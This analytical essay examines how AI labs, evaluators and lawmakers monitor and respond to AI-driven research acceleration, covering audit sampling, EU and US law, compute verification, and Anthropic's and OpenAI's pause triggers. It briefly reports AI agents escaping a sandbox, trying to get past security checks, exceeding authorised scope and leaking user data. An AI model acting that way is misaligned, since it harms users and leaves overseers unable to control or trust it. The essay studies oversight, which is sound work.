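"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to miss whatever they don't get to.

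Whether he is right depends on how common the problem is. If evaluators read *n* records chosen at random, and a share *p* of all records show a serious problem, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Six people who check 300 records have a 95% chance of finding a problem that appears in one record in 100, however many records there are in total. For a problem that appears in one record in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%. They can therefore detect a common fault, provided that they choose the sample themselves and recognise the fault. They would probably miss a single disastrous decision unless an employee told them where to look, so even a few private interviews are valuable.

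Capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the company it evaluates, is harder to measure. AI companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that annoys a company may lose the access it needs to do its work. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but KSL reports that they give it free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. That is a little at odds with Anthropic's own view that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

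METR's behaviour so far is evidence against capture. It said publicly that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Less well-known evaluators might have more to lose from such criticism. A government body could reduce the pressure on evaluators by assigning them to companies and paying them from an industry-wide fee, although companies might then try to influence that body instead.

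### What the law requires

No law discussed here specifically requires a company to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, though several require reports on related matters. This gap matters because a loop of AI improving AI could begin with a model that only the company can use.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Refusing access can lead to a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company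 with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate this summer, that would be almost $2 billion.

But the act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the EU market. Its preamble largely exempts models used for purely internal processes, so a research model that a company never releases may fall outside the act. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act, developers should consider risks throughout a model's development. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as one possible source of risk, which gives companies a reason to examine automation but does not require them to report regular figures on it.

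California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials may learn of a problem without the public knowing. A developer would have to assess research automation if its plan treated it as a source of catastrophic risk, but each developer writes its own plan and could leave that out.

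The law's definition of an incident is narrow in places. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the July attack on Hugging Face did not. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to get past automated security checks, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this provision applies. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so they have no deadline for an incident they fail to notice.

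SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a company earning $65 billion a year takes in about every eight minutes. The law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may well discourage concealment more than the fines do. Investigators with legal powers can also help, if California is right that OpenAI told them of far more losses of control than it had made public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but it sets up an office to oversee developers and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law specifically requires developers to report on research automation.

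California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Participation would have been voluntary, and each certifier's rules would have determined whether it examined internal models. Competition for customers might also have given certifiers a reason to be lenient. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct, but it would not have required AI companies to hire an auditor. Anyone relying on either bill, or on Illinois's SB 315, should check whether the final text requires outside audits and whether those audits cover models in internal use.

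| Measure | Legal force | Reports on internal models | Reports on research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Limited, with purely internal use largely exempt | No specific duty |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Yes, as summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No specific duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California | No specific duty |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Optional certification | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the certifier |
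| California AB 1405, 2025 version | Would bind auditors, not developers | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty |

In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that broke the pledge would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord may have sped up the arrangements described above, since Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access.

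The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 proposals in 2026 that would fill part of this gap. It wants companies to share information about trends and risks in research automation. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage those risks. Amodei's proposals for legislation would go further by giving evaluators a legal right to work inside every frontier company.

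IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing agency, to receive at least $84 million a year and advise senior officials directly. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in that much in about 11 hours, so cost is a weak objection to government monitoring on this scale. Finding enough experts who don't already work for AI companies could be much harder than funding the work.

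### Watching from outside

Large AI projects are difficult to hide because they need so many chips. The size of a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of capacity, they would do about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the level at which SB 53 begins to apply. They would need around 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Sales records, planning applications, grid connections and satellite images can reveal a site of that size.

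This calculation puts an upper limit on what a company could train, but it is little help in working out what the company is doing. The same building uses similar amounts of power whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of agents that do AI research. Counting chips is therefore a good way to find a large undeclared project, but it doesn't measure research automation well.

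The ceiling also becomes less informative as algorithms improve. If better methods make each unit of computing power three times as effective every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years. A site with that many chips would use about 15 megawatts and be much easier to disguise as an ordinary data centre.

IFP recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track where American chips go. It also wants intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing power abroad without the host country's cooperation. These measures would help the US government watch China, but they would reveal little about what American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. The government needs reporting laws or evaluators inside the companies to learn that.

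Intelligence collection may also fail to show states when to act. Some strategists hope a country could deter a rival from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that the country would first have to know when the project was becoming dangerous. Chips and data centres are unreliable signs, because a decisive improvement in algorithms might be invisible to satellites. Research can also spread across many sites, or move faster than analysts can follow. More aggressive spying might look like preparation for an attack.

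Errors here also have much worse consequences than in ordinary monitoring. An alarm that is right one time in three can justify sending in an evaluator, but certainly not attacking another country's data centres. I think the objection is strong against relying on spies alone, but weaker against an agreement under which each side lets the other check specific claims.

### Verification between states

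An agreement to limit AI development would need a way to check it that reveals as little as possible. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), for rules on large training runs. It works roughly like this:

1. Governments keep track of the owners of advanced chips, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
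3. The developer keeps records of how it trained each model.
4. Inspectors check a random sample of chips and confirm that the fingerprints match a declared training run, partly by repeating small pieces of it.

By the same sampling formula, if a developer used 5% of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in that run. But they would learn nothing about chips missing from the register, so the first step matters most. Smuggled chips, or chips a country makes for itself, would weaken the whole system.

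A limit on research automation would be harder to verify than a limit on training. Agents doing AI research do not need one enormous training run, and their work can look much like other programming. Inspectors might have to read what the agents were doing, which would expose the methods companies most want to protect. A rival state's inspectors would be even less welcome than METR's staff, because they could take those methods back to their own country. A machine that checks the records and reports only whether the developer kept to the limit could partly solve this, but both countries would have to trust whoever built it.

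IFP treats this as technology governments still have to develop. It proposes that the US testing agency and industry lead a consortium to build prototypes, provide hardware for testing them, run prize competitions and build a data centre whose activity others could fully verify. It also suggests using the US government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare for verification.

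One of IFP's criteria is that a measure should be worth having even if research automation is harmless. A register of chip sales probably meets it, because it also helps enforce export controls. The case for an expensive verifiable data centre depends more on whether countries will ever want an agreement. The same set of proposals includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead, which could make China less willing to sign an agreement. But if a serious incident persuaded both governments to accept a limit, they could not verify it quickly without tested equipment.

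## What happens when a warning threshold is crossed

A warning threshold is useful only if someone has decided in advance what to do when it is crossed. AI companies try to do this with if-then commitments. A complete commitment has a measurable trigger, a promised response, a decision-maker and a deadline. For example, a dam operator might promise to open the floodgates within an hour if the duty engineer finds the water above 40 metres. Without a deadline, a company can admit that it has crossed a threshold and still take a year to respond.

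### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The version in force since July gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could find a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

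1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

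The February wording of this definition left unclear whether it meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress, and added in July that the threshold is not met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The condition about causes leaves the most room for judgement. According to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's scores in the spring already showed progress accelerating by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the faster trend is taken to begin. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to its human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

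### The statements of November 2026

Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold in documents for people thinking of buying its shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
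| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the determination concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving and what the company expects from the next ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

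Relying on forecasts is sensible, since benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts, because it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

The determination may have come late. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, 118 days before the determination. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against a date that early.

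### What the policy required

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists what it plans to do at that point:

- carry out ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internals
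- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets target dates, but Anthropic calls its goals public aims rather than "hard commitments".

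The policy's deadlines are mostly for publishing reports. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. A determination about models that do not exist yet doesn't clearly trigger the 30-day deadline.

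Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve, but even then no outsider has a vote.

The policy requires delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. It would be hard to show that no rival is close now that GPT-6 Astra is on sale. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic must match them before continuing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it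 does not commit to doing so.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to a stricter rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Under such a rule, Anthropic might well have had to stop training after the November determination.

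Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition. It reasoned that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research at the frontier. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei still thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", as he wrote in his November essay.

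thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a follow-up post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve little. But if a pause depends on what competitors do, the promise is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself how close the race is.

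### What Anthropic has done so far

Before the determination, Anthropic had already finished one of its planned measures, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates its completion to 6 October, almost three months early. For its filters against biological weapons, the company compared the system with the results of bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding such flaws. The system should help against misuse, but it does not slow automated research.

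Two later steps could slow it slightly. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any security incident, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. It has also adopted the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times reports that the wait could grow longer, but does not connect either step with the November determination.

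In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little. Even if a runaway loop took six more generations of models to reach a critical level, which he thinks is optimistic, six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

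### OpenAI's pauses and withheld model

OpenAI has stopped more work than Anthropic, mostly in response to incidents. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The August dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

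| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| Training and testing of its most capable models | Incidents including an agent's use of an outside chatbot, which leaked users' images | Unclear whether it had ended by 1 December |
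| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date reported |

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. It has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that at least some of the work stopped in September has resumed. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the four, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public, whereas the pauses came after agents had got out.

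Anthropic had a written trigger and has responded mildly to reaching it. OpenAI responded more strongly by halting work on its best models, but it had not announced a trigger for doing so. Nobody outside the company could have predicted the pause, and nobody can tell whether a similar incident next year would lead to another.

OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before each capability threshold, which would make the trigger more explicit. This demonstration resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

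To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each next piece of text)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little computation. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is serious because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reasoning models. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

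OpenAI says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and gives this as a reason for common standards. Anthropic used much the same argument to justify dropping its pledge. Both companies would find it easier to keep a promise to stop if their rivals had to make the same promise.

### How early a trigger has to be

Models keep improving while a review is under way. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, as METR's recent figures suggest, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) during a review lasting *t* months. If the pace of progress doubled, the doubling time would fall to two months.

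| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's wait | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 30 days, the policy's deadline for an extra analysis | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 11 weeks, METR's review at Anthropic | 1.55 | 2.4 |
| 6 months, the longest gap between risk reports | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months, an annual audit | 8 | 64 |

An auditor who visits once a year would therefore find agents that can handle tasks eight times as long as on the last visit. Task length is only one measure of capability, and these agents are not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Still, safeguards that were adequate at the last visit may no longer work on the new models.

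A trigger has to go off early enough to leave time for everything that follows it:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(total delay / doubling time)

Suppose a company decides that it needs much stronger security before agents can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. It needs a month to test a model, 11 weeks for an outside review and six months to install the protections, which adds up to about nine and a half months. The trigger should then be about 31 hours if the length of tasks agents can do doubles every four months, or about six hours if it doubles every two months.

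Measurement error is a reason to set the trigger even lower. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 61 hours. A company that waited for the central estimate to pass 31 hours would have acted about five and a half months later than one that acted when the upper end passed 31 hours.

Anthropic's policy acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding responses. An earlier threshold for acceleration might be a 1.5-fold increase in the rate of progress, whatever the cause. This threshold would trigger a response without months of argument about how much of the increase came from AI.

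### The cost of false alarms

Triggers set early will sometimes cause false alarms. In the earlier example of an alarm that catches nine events in ten, false alarms occurred in 9.5% of quarters, or about four times in ten years. A company that stopped frontier training for two weeks after each one would lose about eight weeks of training over the decade, while six-month stops would add up to nearly two years.

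A pause would make patients wait longer for any treatments that AI helps to discover, and a less careful rival might take the lead. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best ones, so a six-month pause could erase a company's whole advantage. Staff who have sat through several false alarms may also ignore a real one.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much harm it could prevent. A company should pause if

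probability of danger > cost of the pause / harm it would prevent

Suppose a two-week pause costs $1 billion and acting in time would prevent $50 billion of damage. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2%. A six-month pause would cost 13 times as much, so the probability would have to exceed 26%. The alarm in the example is right 32% of the time, which easily justifies the short pause and only just justifies the long one. Either pause would be wasted if the company did nothing with the time, because the danger would return when training restarted.

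A company could therefore start with a short pause and extend it only if an investigation confirmed the danger. Two weeks is enough to search logs and repeat tests, but METR needed eleven weeks to study Anthropic's research. An outside review of that kind would have to start at an earlier trigger, while training continued, to be ready when the company had to decide whether to extend the pause.
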